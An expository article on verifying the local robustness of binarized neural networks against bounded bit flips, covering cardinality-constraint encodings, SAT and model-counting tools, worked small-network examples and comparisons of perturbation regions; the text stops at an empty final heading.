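# Local Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks Within a Hamming-Distance Neighbourhood

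## What is a binarized neural network, and what does it mean to verify one near an input?

A binarized neural network (BNN) restricts its weights and neuron outputs to two values, +1 and −1. An ordinary network typically stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number and passes real numbers between layers. A BNN needs only one bit for each weight and neuron output, so if its inputs are also bits, it computes a Boolean function that maps a row of ones and zeros to a class. Computer scientists have long had programs that answer questions about Boolean functions exactly. In local robustness verification, the question is whether changing up to r bits of a given input, in any combination, can change the BNN's answer.

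*Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for training BNNs, with the aim of reducing the memory and computation a network needs. A BNN takes 32 times less memory than the same network in 32-bit numbers. Multiplying two values that are each +1 or −1 needs only an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when two bits agree. A processor can pack 32 inputs and 32 weights into two registers and handle all 32 connections with three instructions: XNOR, a count of the ones, and an addition. On MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits, the network ran seven times faster this way than with an unoptimised version of the same code, and was just as accurate. Comparing against unoptimised code slightly overstates the gain; a large matrix multiplication ran 3.4 times faster than with Nvidia's tuned library.

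These savings matter most on small devices. *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) describes BNNs running on an Intel Curie, a low-power chip on an Arduino board, and *Pruning Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) lists robotics and medical implants among the fields where power consumption limits the use of ordinary networks. Binarization also reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the better of the two BNNs that Courbariaux and colleagues trained had an error rate of 10.15%, against 7.62% for the best unbinarized network in their comparison. The 2025 survey reports that a significant gap remains on complex tasks and in deep networks.

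### The layers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, describe a BNN as a chain of internal blocks followed by one output block. An internal block takes a vector x of n values, each +1 or −1, and every neuron in the block turns that vector into a single new value. The neuron first forms a weighted sum, with weights w1 to wn that are each +1 or −1 and a real number b, the bias:

y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

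Batch normalisation then shifts and rescales the sum using four constants fixed during training: a mean μ, a standard deviation σ (always positive), a scale α and an offset γ.

z = α·(y − μ)/σ + γ

Finally, the neuron applies the sign function, which outputs +1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. The outputs of all the neurons in the block form the input vector of the next block.

The output block computes one weighted sum per class, with no sign function, and uses it as the class's score. It then returns the class with the highest score, an operation called argmax. In BDD4BNN, the first class in the list wins a tie.

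Definitions vary a little between papers. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) and *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) also allow a weight of 0, which removes the connection. The inputs vary more. Courbariaux and colleagues fed 8-bit pixels into the first layer, so only the later layers were fully binary. Counting flipped input bits makes sense only if the inputs are bits, so work on Hamming distance usually converts images to black and white first.

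### From a neuron to a cardinality constraint

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) gave the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep network. It showed that a neuron can be treated as logic even though batch normalisation uses real numbers.

In a neuron's weighted sum, each product of a weight and an input is +1 if the two agree and −1 if they differ. If m of the n inputs agree with their weights, the sum is m − (n − m), or 2m − n. So the neuron's output depends on its input only through m, which hardware computes with the XNOR-and-count trick.

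We can write the inputs as Boolean values, with 1 for +1 and 0 for −1. (The conversion is (x + 1)/2; the BDD4BNN paper prints the reverse formula by mistake.) A literal is a Boolean variable or its negation. If we choose the literal xi where the weight is +1 and ¬xi where the weight is −1, then m is the number of chosen literals that are true.

The neuron outputs 1 when α·(2m − n + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0. If α is positive, rearranging gives

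m ≥ ½·(n + μ − b − γσ/α)

and since m is a whole number, rounding the right-hand side up to the next integer k changes nothing. The neuron therefore outputs 1 exactly when at least k of its n literals are true. A condition of this form is a cardinality constraint. Five real constants have collapsed into one integer, without any approximation.

If α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the neuron outputs 1 when the number of true *negated* literals is at least ½·(n − μ + b + γσ/α), again rounded up. If α is zero, the input has no effect and the sign of γ determines the output. An implementation that follows the text of the 2018 paper will get the negative case wrong, because the text changes the rounding but does not reverse the inequality. Zhang and colleagues handle this case correctly.

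Narodytska and colleagues give the example of a neuron with two inputs, weights +1 and −1, b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The formula gives ½·(2 − 0.1 + 0.5 − 1.667), about 0.37, which rounds up to 1, so the neuron outputs 1 when at least one of x1 and ¬x2 is true. Only the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1 fails this condition, and the original arithmetic gives a negative z for that input, about −0.044.

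The output block can be encoded the same way. Class j beats class j′ when its score is higher, and the difference between the two scores depends only on the neurons whose weights for the two classes differ. This comparison is another cardinality constraint. With s classes, each class needs s − 1 comparisons, so a ten-class digit recogniser has 90 of them. In a deep network, the output of one constraint is also an input to others, so the encodings give every neuron its own variable y, which is true if and only if the neuron's constraint holds. Jia and Rinard call this a "reified" cardinality constraint, while Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) call it "conditional".

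### A five-input example

A network small enough to check by hand will help explain what follows. It has five input bits (x1 to x5), three hidden neurons and two classes (0 and 1). All biases are zero and there is no batch normalisation, so each hidden neuron's threshold is 5/2 rounded up, which is 3. The table gives each neuron in both notations and the number of its literals that are true at the input u = (1,1,1,0,0).

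| Neuron | Weights on x1 to x5 | Outputs 1 when | True literals at u |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 | x1 + x2 + x3 + ¬x4 + ¬x5 ≥ 3 | 5 |
| h2 | +1, +1, −1, +1, −1 | x1 + x2 + ¬x3 + x4 + ¬x5 ≥ 3 | 3 |
| h3 | −1, +1, +1, −1, +1 | ¬x1 + x2 + x3 + ¬x4 + x5 ≥ 3 | 3 |

The network outputs class 1 if at least two of the hidden neurons are 1. In the +1/−1 form, class 1 has weights (+1, +1, +1) on the hidden neurons and class 0 has (−1, −1, −1). With three hidden neurons, the two scores cannot tie.

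At u all three neurons fire, so the network outputs class 1. In +1/−1 form, u becomes (+1, +1, +1, −1, −1) and the weighted sums are 5, 1 and 1, all positive. h1 could lose two of its true literals and still fire, but h2 and h3 each have only as many true literals as their thresholds require, so either one switches off if a single flip makes one of its true literals false.

### Neighbourhoods and counterexamples

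The Hamming distance between two bit vectors of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, the distance between (1,1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0,1) is 2. The neighbourhood R(u, r), with centre u and radius r, is the set of all inputs at distance at most r from u. It contains only u when r = 0, grows very quickly as r increases, and contains every possible input when r equals the number of input bits.

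A neighbourhood is itself a cardinality constraint. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the same u and r = 2. At most two bits may differ from u, so at least three must agree, which gives x1 + x2 + x3 + ¬x4 + ¬x5 ≥ 3. This is also the definition of h1. The two match because a neuron counts how many input bits agree with its weights. When α is positive, such a neuron outputs 1 on all inputs within some Hamming distance of its weight vector, and the weight vector of h1 is u in the other notation. So h1 outputs 1 on every input in R(u, 2) and on no others.

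A network is locally robust on R(u, r) if every input in that set receives the class expected for u. An input in the set that receives another class is a counterexample, or adversarial example. Flipping x2 in the example changes the input to (1,0,1,0,0). h1 then has four true literals, but h2 and h3 have two each, so h2 and h3 switch off and the network outputs 0. If the expected class is 1, this input is a counterexample and the network is not robust at u even for r = 1.

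Papers differ on what "the class expected for u" means. Narodytska and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues take it to be the true class of u, the label a person would give. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, and Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, take it to be the class the network assigns to u. So do Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, who measure the robustness of an input as the Hamming distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently. Yang and colleagues avoid the choice by including the expected output in the question along with the input.

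Both definitions give the same verdict when the network classifies u correctly, but their verdicts can differ when it misclassifies u. Suppose the true class of u in the example were 0. Under the true-label definition, u is already a counterexample at radius 0, so no radius is safe, and the input with x2 flipped, which the network assigns to class 0, now counts as correct. Under the own-prediction definition, the network is still trivially robust at radius 0, and the flipped input is still a counterexample. Any published robustness figure that includes misclassified test images therefore depends on which definition the researchers used.

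Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, add a third definition, which compares the network's answer on the changed input with the true class of *the changed input*. This is arguably what people care about, since flipping enough pixels can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, and a network that then answers 8 is correct. All three definitions agree if the network is right about u and no change within the radius alters the true class. Otherwise they can differ widely. The paper studies classifiers that answer 1 only when every bit on some list is 1. Its formulas imply that if the classifier's list has 20 bits and the true rule's list has only 2, an attacker starting from a random input must flip about 10 bits on average to change the prediction, but needs at most 3 on average to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong. The third definition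 is hard to use in practice because someone has to know the true class of every input in the neighbourhood. Verifiers for BNNs use the other two, so they assume that flipping a few bits doesn't change the true class.

### Three tools for Boolean functions

Once the network and the neighbourhood are both expressed as constraints on bits, robustness can be checked using a single formula. The formula is true when the input lies in R(u, r), every neuron obeys its constraint, and the output is not the expected class.

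A SAT solver is a program that either finds an assignment of true and false to the variables that makes a formula true, in which case the formula is satisfiable, or shows that none exists, in which case it is unsatisfiable. Solvers usually take the formula as a list of clauses that must all hold, where a clause is a set of literals joined by "or". The two-input neuron above outputs 1 exactly when the single clause x1 ∨ ¬x2 holds. An assignment that satisfies the robustness formula contains a counterexample, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, the network is robust on the neighbourhood. The search may not be quick. Goyal and Dutta proved that deciding whether any input gives a two-class BNN a stated output is NP-complete, and no known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. Their proof turns an arbitrary list of clauses into a BNN. A weight of −1 acts as "not". The sign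 of x1 + x2 + x3 + 2 acts as "or", because it is negative only when all three inputs are −1. Subtracting m − 1 from the sum of m clause outputs and taking the sign gives "and".

Model counting means computing how many assignments satisfy a formula. For example, three of the four possible assignments satisfy the clause x1 ∨ ¬x2. In a BNN, the input bits determine the value of every neuron. If they also determine any extra variables the encoding adds, the model count of the robustness formula is the number of counterexamples in the neighbourhood. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020), a survey, explains that a conventional program should be correct on all inputs, but a few counterexamples may be tolerable for a neural network, so it is useful to know how many there are.

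An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) represents a Boolean function as a graph. Each node carries a variable and has two outgoing edges, one for the value 1 and one for 0. Every path tests the variables in the same order and ends at a final node marked 1 or 0. For x1 ∨ ¬x2, the diagram begins at x1. If x1 is 1, the path ends at 1. If x1 is 0, the path goes to x2, and it then ends at 1 if x2 is 0 and at 0 if x2 is 1. The diagram keeps one shared copy of any identical parts. Once the diagram is built, many questions can be answered quickly. For example, counting the satisfying assignments takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Building the diagram takes most of the computation. Shi and colleagues show that the number of nodes in the diagram of a single neuron with +1/−1 weights grows at most roughly with the square of its number of inputs, but no such bound carries over to a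 network of many neurons.

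## Why check the inputs near one chosen input instead of all inputs?

The robustness formula constrains the input to R(u, r). Without this constraint, the formula would cover every possible input, and the same three tools would still work on it. But the formula also requires the output to differ from the expected class. Inside R(u, r), the expected class is the class of u, but for an arbitrary input someone would first have to specify it.

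### Writing down the right answer

People can do this for some networks. The inputs to ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, are a few physical quantities that engineers can state rules about. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes contest networks that perform tasks in databases and video streaming. Some of these networks must give a larger output for a larger input.

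Nobody has such a rule for images. A formula for "is a picture of a 3" would have to accept every way of drawing a 3 and reject everything else, and anyone who had it could use it as the classifier instead of the network. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) likewise argues that specifying the inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the task. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) calls such specifications "often impractical—if not impossible" for images and text, and gives this as the reason research has concentrated on local robustness.

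Local robustness avoids the problem by using the class that the dataset already gives for u. It is usually safe to assume that a barely changed 3 is still a 3. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, add that this requirement suits every network, so each system doesn't need a new one.

This specification is fairly weak, though. A network that outputs class 1 for everything passes the own-prediction version of the test at every input and every radius. Someone also has to choose the radius, and Katz and colleagues note that the right choice depends on the input. An input deep inside a class should tolerate large changes, while one near the border with another class may tolerate almost none. The choice of distance matters too. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives image rotation as an example of a change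 that the usual distances do not capture. The label borrowed from the chosen input may also be doubtful. Geng and colleagues show an MNIST test image labelled 7 that could easily be a 1. A network that passes the test may therefore still be a poor classifier, although a failure close to a clear 3 is certainly an error.

### Networks do fail near their inputs

This matters because trained networks are not robust. Researchers have found many ways to change an image so slightly that a person notices nothing but the network classifies it differently. Narodytska and colleagues list fraud detection, malware detection and road-sign reading among the systems an attacker could fool this way.

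Their own BNNs were fragile in tests where every pixel could change a little, which differs from flipping a few bits. They proved robustness for 138 of the digit images they tried when each pixel could move by one grey level, but for only 21 at three levels and 4 at five levels. The search did not finish on some of the other images, so whether those are robust is unknown.

A high test accuracy doesn't rule this out, because it is measured on unchanged images. The 2026 contest that Ladner and colleagues report on includes three BNNs that recognise German road signs in 43 classes, the best with 96.45% accuracy. For each network, the designers picked three random test images and set five limits, from 1 to 15, on how much any pixel's value may change. This gives 45 questions, each with an eight-minute limit.

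An attack that succeeds shows that the network is not robust, but one that fails doesn't prove that it is, because another attack might succeed. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) argues for verification on the grounds that a proof covers every input in a region, while a test covers only one.

### A smaller set of inputs can be a smaller problem

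Katz and colleagues explain why checking only nearby inputs takes less work for their solver, Reluplex, which handles networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. When the solver can't determine in advance which case applies, it may have to try both, so n undetermined neurons can mean 2ⁿ cases. If all the inputs are close to u, many of the sums stay on one side of zero, and the solver doesn't have to try both cases for those neurons.

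A global check loses this advantage. It also compares two unknown inputs, so the solver has to handle two copies of the network, with twice as many neurons in total. In 2017, Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

Neurons in a BNN can be eliminated in the same way. In the five-input example, class 1 needs two active neurons and h1 is always active in R(u, 2), so the output there is just "h2 or h3". A solver can therefore ignore h1 and search for a counterexample in which h2 and h3 are both inactive.

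Checking only the inputs near one chosen input does not guarantee an easy problem, because a large enough radius covers the whole input space. Goyal and Dutta studied attacks that cover a rectangular window of an image. They showed that deciding whether such an attack can change the class is NP-complete if the attacker can set each pixel in the window separately. Their proof uses a window as large as the image, so it does not establish how hard the problem is for small sets of changes. For a small fixed number of bit flips, one could run the network on every input in the neighbourhood.

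If the attacker has to paint the whole window in a single colour c, the problem becomes easy for any window size. At a given window position, each first-layer sum has the form m·c + q, with m and q constant, so it changes sign at most once as c varies. With k neurons in the first layer, the colour scale splits into at most k + 1 intervals, and every neuron in the network keeps its value within each interval, so it is enough to try one colour from each interval at each position. The single-colour rule helps more by putting the allowed changes at each position on a line than by reducing their number.

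Local checks can also be slow in practice. Katz and colleagues checked whether any class score of a 300-neuron ACAS Xu network could change by more than a given amount near each of five inputs. Some runs took five seconds, but the slowest took 38,161 seconds (more than ten hours) on one machine.

### No useful classifier is robust everywhere

Even with unlimited computing time to check every input, we would find that no BNN is robust at all of them, for any radius r of at least 1, unless it gives every input the same class.

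If a network is not constant, there are two inputs a and b with different classes. Flipping the bits where they differ, one at a time, leads from a to b, so the class must change at some step. The inputs just before and just after that step are one flip apart and have different classes, so the network is not robust at either of them, even for r = 1.

In the example, we can start from u = (1,1,1,0,0), which has class 1, and flip the bits from left to right until we reach (0,0,0,1,1), which has class 0.

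| Input | Active neurons | Class |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,0,0) | h1, h2, h3 | 1 |
| (0,1,1,0,0) | h1, h3 | 1 |
| (0,0,1,0,0) | h1, h3 | 1 |
| (0,0,0,0,0) | none | 0 |
| (0,0,0,1,0) | h2 | 0 |
| (0,0,0,1,1) | none | 0 |

The class changes at the third flip. Retraining the network could move this border, but only a constant network has no border at all.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove a general version in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. For real-valued inputs, they draw a straight line between two inputs with different classes. The class changes at some point on the line, and inputs of another class lie arbitrarily close to that point, so the classifier isn't robust there for any radius above zero. They extend the result to discrete inputs, provided the radius allows at least one feature to change.

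They then searched for such pairs in 13 BNNs from Jia and Rinard's work, eight for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10, with between 1,100 and 6,244 neurons. Their formula contained two copies of the network, each with its own input, and required the inputs to be close and the classes to differ. In one set of runs, "close" meant that a single input feature could change to any value. In the other, every feature could change by one step on the coarse scale these networks use for pixel values. They used a solver for pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are like cardinality constraints except that each literal can have its own weight, and ran it on a laptop with a 600-second limit.

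The solver found a pair every time. With one changed feature, it took 0.24 to 158 seconds, and under six seconds for ten of the 13 networks. With small changes to all features, it took 0.13 to 34 seconds.

The proof already guaranteed the outcome, so the only new information is the speed. That speed also qualifies what Katz and colleagues found about the computation required. The solver easily handled two copies of a network with thousands of neurons because it only had to find one pair, rather than rule out every pair to prove that none exists. It was also free to choose both inputs, and the formula didn't require either one to look like a digit or a photograph.

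Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to deliver local robustness are misguided, and that any classifier declared locally robust "is guaranteed not to be so". They are right about a classifier that someone declares robust after checking a sample of inputs. But a proof of R(u, r) is a claim about u, so a fragile input elsewhere doesn't refute it. In the example, u is not robust at radius 1, but its neighbour (1,1,1,0,1) is, because flipping any one of its five bits leaves it in class 1.

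Local checks are still useful for explaining predictions. The procedure starts with all the bits of u fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, a solver checks whether some setting of the released bits changes the class. If so, the procedure fixes the latest bit again. The bits that remain fixed are enough to guarantee the prediction. In the example, starting from x5, the procedure can release x4 and x5 but has to keep x1, x2 and x3 fixed. As long as those three are all 1, the network outputs class 1 whatever the values of x4 and x5.

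Other researchers have weakened global robustness so that a useful network can satisfy it. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra answer meaning "cannot certify" and requires only that no two nearby inputs receive different ordinary classes. At radius 1, every path of single-bit flips from an input in class 1 to an input in class 0 must therefore pass through an input that gets the extra answer.

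Katz and colleagues instead limit how much the class scores may change when the input changes slightly. But a small change in the scores can still change the class, as Izza and Marques-Silva point out. A BNN's scores are also hard to keep smooth because the sign function makes them jump. For example, flipping x2 at u changes the score of class 1 from 3 to −1.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, look for the smallest bound at which a global guarantee holds. With a three-hour limit, their verifier reduced the average gap between its lower and upper estimates to 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an earlier tool, but still did not determine the bound exactly.

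### Do a few neighbourhoods tell us enough?

A verdict about R(u, r) applies only to inputs inside it. The neighbourhoods that researchers check are tiny compared with the input space, and can contain no other input from the dataset. Geng and colleagues measured the distance between MNIST images by the largest change in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. No two images of the same digit were within 0.05 of each other, the largest radius in the 2021 verification contest, so neighbourhoods of that radius around the training images covered 0% of the test images.

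Their alternative is to define a region by which neurons are on, and which are off, for at least 99% of the training images of a digit. For the digit 1, they proved that every input with this pattern gets the class 1, however far it is from any training image. The pattern covered 84% of the test images of that digit. Their networks used ReLUs, so it is an open question whether the patterns of a BNN would cover as much.

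Published verdicts are also a poor guide to a network's overall robustness, because contest designers often choose images that make the problems hard. For one set of problems in the 2026 contest, on vision transformers (a type of image classifier), they discarded the images on which a standard attack succeeded and those that a quick method could verify. The share of "robust" verdicts on the remaining images is useful for comparing verifiers, but it doesn't estimate how often the network is robust.

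The objection about coverage is much weaker if the sample is fair. Almost all of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of MNIST size look like static, and a digit reader will not have to classify them. If the test images are a random sample of the images the network will receive in use, the share of test images with a safe neighbourhood estimates the share of images in use that have one, just as test accuracy estimates future accuracy. Katz and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as a partial remedy. According to *gRoMA* (2023), a safety-critical system can be robust enough in practice if adversarial inputs are sufficiently unlikely. Izza and Marques-Silva reply that a sample may misrepresent the real inputs and that unlikely inputs can still occur. Both points are fair, but they apply equally to test accuracy.

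Another way to avoid the coverage problem is to check each input when it arrives, which *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* calls on-line certification. The system then needs no guarantee about inputs it never receives, but its verifier must be fast enough to keep up with the inputs it does receive. The system must also use the own-prediction definition of robustness, because new inputs don't have labels yet.

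*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) raises a different doubt. Training involves chance, so one counterexample near u is hardly surprising. The paper therefore presents a tool that estimates the number of counterexamples for BNNs. In the example, only one of the six inputs in R(u, 1) is a counterexample. If faulty hardware flips bits at random, one counterexample in six inputs is a much smaller problem than five in six. But an attacker who knows the network needs only one, so for that threat what matters is whether any counterexample exists.

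## What does a Hamming-distance neighbourhood contain, and what does it leave out?

The cardinality constraint given earlier for R(u, 2), with u = (1,1,1,0,0), counts the bits that agree with u. It can equally count the bits that differ:

¬x1 + ¬x2 + ¬x3 + x4 + x5 ≤ 2

For any other u and r, the literal for position j is ¬xj if uj = 1 and xj if uj = 0, and at most r of these literals may be true.

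Singh and colleagues describe the same region in terms of flips. They give each bit a variable τj that is 1 if the bit flips, and the region becomes τ1 + … + τn ≤ r. Because u and the weights are fixed, every literal in the first layer turns into either τj or ¬τj. In the five-input example, h2 and h3 become

h2: ¬τ1 + ¬τ2 + τ3 + τ4 + ¬τ5 ≥ 3

h3: τ1 + ¬τ2 + ¬τ3 + ¬τ4 + τ5 ≥ 3

This form shows which flips are dangerous. Flipping x1, x3, x4 or x5 makes a true literal false in one of the two neurons and a false literal true in the other, while flipping x2 makes a true literal false in both.

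### How many inputs are there?

There are "n choose k" ways to flip exactly k of n bits, so the neighbourhood contains

|R(u, r)| = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, r)

inputs. The table gives the sizes for 100 inputs (a 10 × 10 image) and 784 inputs (a full-size MNIST image).

| r | 100 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 785 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 307,721 |
| 3 | 166,751 | 80,315,705 |
| 4 | 4,087,976 | 15,701,874,581 |
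| 5 | 79,375,496 | about 2.45 trillion |
| 6 | 1,271,427,896 | about 319 trillion |

For a fixed r, the size of the neighbourhood is a polynomial in n of degree r, so doubling n multiplies the size by roughly 2ʳ. The size becomes exponential only if r grows with n, which is also when the robustness question becomes hard in theory.

At small radii, plain enumeration, which means running the network on every input in the neighbourhood, can compete with specialised verification tools. With the XNOR-and-count trick, one processor core should be able to check a million inputs per second on the small networks in this literature, though this is an estimate. Zhang and colleagues timed their tool, which builds decision diagrams, against an approximate counter and an earlier diagram method, but not against enumeration. For a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, their tool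 took 45 seconds on average at r = 4 and 1,147 seconds at r = 5. At that estimated rate, enumeration would take about 4 seconds and 80 seconds.

The tool was much faster than enumeration on their network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 30, 50, 50 and 50 neurons. It took 7 seconds at r = 4 and 238 seconds at r = 6, whereas enumeration would take more than four hours and about ten years, respectively. A finished diagram can also be used to answer further questions with little computation. Still, a successful verification at radius 2 or 3 on a small image does not show that a more sophisticated method than enumeration was needed.

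### Counterexamples as a count and as a share

The number of counterexamples never falls as r grows, because each neighbourhood contains all the smaller ones, but the fraction of the neighbourhood that is counterexamples can fall, as in the example.

| r | Inputs | Counterexamples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 26 | 11 | 42.3% |
| 4 | 31 | 15 | 48.4% |
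| 5 | 32 | 16 | 50.0% |

At r = 1, only flipping x2 changes the class. Increasing r to 2 adds ten inputs, all safe, because any second flip on top of x2 restores a true literal to h2 or h3. At r = 3, h1 switches off as well, and all ten new inputs are counterexamples.

The same thing happens in trained networks. For an image of the digit 1, Zhang and colleagues' 784-input network misclassified 49,016 inputs at r = 2 (15.9% of the neighbourhood), about 17 million at r = 3 (21.1%) and about 2.8 billion at r = 4 (17.6%).

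The share of counterexamples in a neighbourhood depends mostly on the inputs at the maximum distance. With 784 inputs and r = 4, 99.5% of the inputs in the neighbourhood differ from u in exactly four bits. If every single-bit flip changed the class but no larger change did, the network would be as fragile as possible at distance 1, yet the share of counterexamples at r = 4 would be only 0.000005%. A low share at r = 4 therefore doesn't show that the network is robust to noise that usually flips only one bit.

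### Other regions around the same input

Zhang and colleagues use a second kind of region, in which a chosen set I of pixels may take any values and all the others stay fixed. This region contains 2 to the power |I| inputs. In the five-input example, freeing x4 and x5 gives four inputs, all in class 1. Freeing only x2 gives two inputs, one of which is a counterexample.

A Hamming-distance neighbourhood and a region made by freeing chosen pixels can't substitute for each other, because each contains inputs that the other leaves out. Freeing the top row of a 28 × 28 image gives about 268 million inputs, including one with all 28 pixels of that row flipped, but none with a flipped pixel anywhere else. For an image of a 4, the 784-input network correctly classified all 319 trillion inputs within six flips. With the top row of the same image freed, it misclassified 19.6 million inputs, or 7.3%.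 The top row of an MNIST image is normally blank, and marks there are an ordinary kind of damage that would not stop a person from seeing a 4. Despite its size, the six-flip neighbourhood contains none of these misclassified inputs, because each has at least seven flipped pixels.

Singh and colleagues combine the two ideas by choosing which pixels may flip and limiting how many may flip at once. For 5 × 5 images, they let 16 pixels change, at most eight at a time, which gives only 39,203 inputs. For 7 × 7 images, they let 32 pixels change and set the limit at 32, so it has no effect. For full-size images, they choose 256 pixels that are usually dark and allow up to 128 flips. With that many flips, the image may no longer show the same digit.

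Much of the other work on BNNs limits how far each pixel's grey level may move. In the tests by Narodytska and colleagues, the network's first two layers turned the grey image into bits. A small change in brightness can flip a bit only if the pixel is already close to its threshold. With a threshold of 127.5 and a limit of 5, for example, only pixels with grey levels from 123 to 132 can flip. For the later layers, this is a free-pixel region in which the image determines which pixels are free, and any number of them may flip together. A high-contrast image may have no such pixels, and the network then passes the test even if flipping a single bit would change its answer.

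Kim and Luedtke's formulation works with several distances. The L1 distance adds up the changes to all the inputs, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one input. If every input is a 0 or a 1, L1 is the Hamming distance and L2 is its square root. L∞ doesn't give a useful neighbourhood in that case, because any two different inputs are at distance 1, so a limit below 1 allows no change and a limit of 1 allows every input. According to their literature survey, the papers that used SAT solvers limited L∞, while the two that counted misclassified inputs limited L1. Radii from these two groups are therefore not comparable.

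An occlusion covers part of an image, as a piece of tape might cover part of a road sign. In *OccRob*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) give an example in which changing a 5 × 5 patch makes a network classify a 70 km/h sign as 30 km/h. In another example, a 3 × 3 patch of a single colour is enough to change the classification. They point out that the usual distances describe occlusion badly, because it changes a few neighbouring pixels by a large amount. An L∞ limit high enough to let one pixel turn from white to black also lets every other pixel change by as much.

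A Hamming limit does better, since it allows large changes to a few pixels, but it doesn't require those pixels to be next to each other. On a 28 × 28 black-and-white image, a 5 × 5 patch has 576 possible positions and two possible colours, so there are at most 1,152 occluded images. A Hamming neighbourhood may need a radius of 25 to contain them all, and it would then have about 10⁴⁷ inputs. A proof of robustness on that neighbourhood would cover every patch, but a counterexample might change 25 scattered pixels, which wouldn't show whether tape could cause a misclassification.

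This is consistent with Goyal and Dutta's complexity results, described in the previous section: the problem is NP-complete when each pixel in the window can change separately, but takes only polynomial time when the whole window has one colour c. They give a small example with six pixels, four of them covered. The two first-layer neurons have sums 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, which change sign at c = −1 and c = −1.5, so it is enough to test the colours −1.6, −1.5 and −1. The network assigns these to classes 3, 1 and 3. The original image is in class 3, so the network is not robust, but only colours from −1.5 up to but not including −1 reveal this, and a test of whole-number colours would miss it.

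For a 28 × 28 grey image, a 5 × 5 window and 30 first-layer neurons, Goyal and Dutta's method needs at most 576 × 31 = 17,856 runs of the network. Guo and colleagues prove that the single-colour occlusion problem is NP-complete for networks with ReLU neurons. One likely reason for the difference is that a ReLU neuron, unlike a sign neuron, can pass on a value that still varies with the window's colour, so later neurons may switch at additional colours. But Guo and colleagues also let the window sit between pixels, which Goyal and Dutta do not, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of binarization.

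The table compares these regions for an image whose pixels have already become bits.

| Region | What may change | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming neighbourhood | Any bits, at most r of them | C(n, 0) + … + C(n, r) |
| Free pixels | Any bits in a chosen set I | 2 to the power \|I\| |
| Free pixels with a limit | At most r bits in the set I | C(\|I\|, 0) + … + C(\|I\|, r) |
| Brightness limit before binarization | All pixels near their thresholds | 2 to the power of the number of such pixels |
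| Single-colour window | One rectangle, set to all 0 or all 1 | At most 2 × the number of positions |
| Window with separate pixels | Any bits in one rectangle | At most 2 to the power of its area × the number of positions |

### When is a flipped bit a small change?

Hamming distance suits inputs that are naturally black and white, such as a scanned page with specks of dirt, and lists of independent yes/no features, where one flip changes one answer. It does not suit bits that depend on each other. For example, if three bits record which of three categories applies, changing the category flips two bits, while a single flip leaves the input with no category or with two. A solver may then report a counterexample that could never occur, unless someone adds constraints to exclude it.

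Hamming distance can be a poor match for human judgement of images. Suppose a 5 × 5 image shows a 1 as a vertical line down the middle column. Moving the line one pixel to the right turns off five pixels and turns on five others, so the distance is 10, although a person would see no important change. Adding two pixels to the left of the line's top end turns the 1 into a 7 at a distance of only 2, so any radius large enough to include the shifted 1 also includes the 7.

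Inputs with more than one bit per pixel cause another problem, because the number of flipped bits may not match the change in brightness. In ordinary 8-bit binary, grey level 127 is 01111111 and level 128 is 10000000. Changing one to the other takes eight flips, while flipping only the first bit changes the brightness by 128 levels.

Jia and Rinard use a thermometer encoding, which avoids this. A pixel that can take any level from a to b gets b − a bits, and its level equals a plus the number of ones. Extra clauses require the ones to come first, so each level has only one encoding and each step up or down flips one bit. With this encoding, Hamming distance is the total number of steps over all pixels, which is L1 distance again, although Jia and Rinard limit L∞ distance. Keeping several levels also preserves more of the image. Their small MNIST network, with brightness rounded to steps of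 0.1, reached 97.14% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for an earlier network of the same architecture with one-bit inputs. The two networks were trained differently, so the extra levels may not account for the whole gain.

### Choosing a radius

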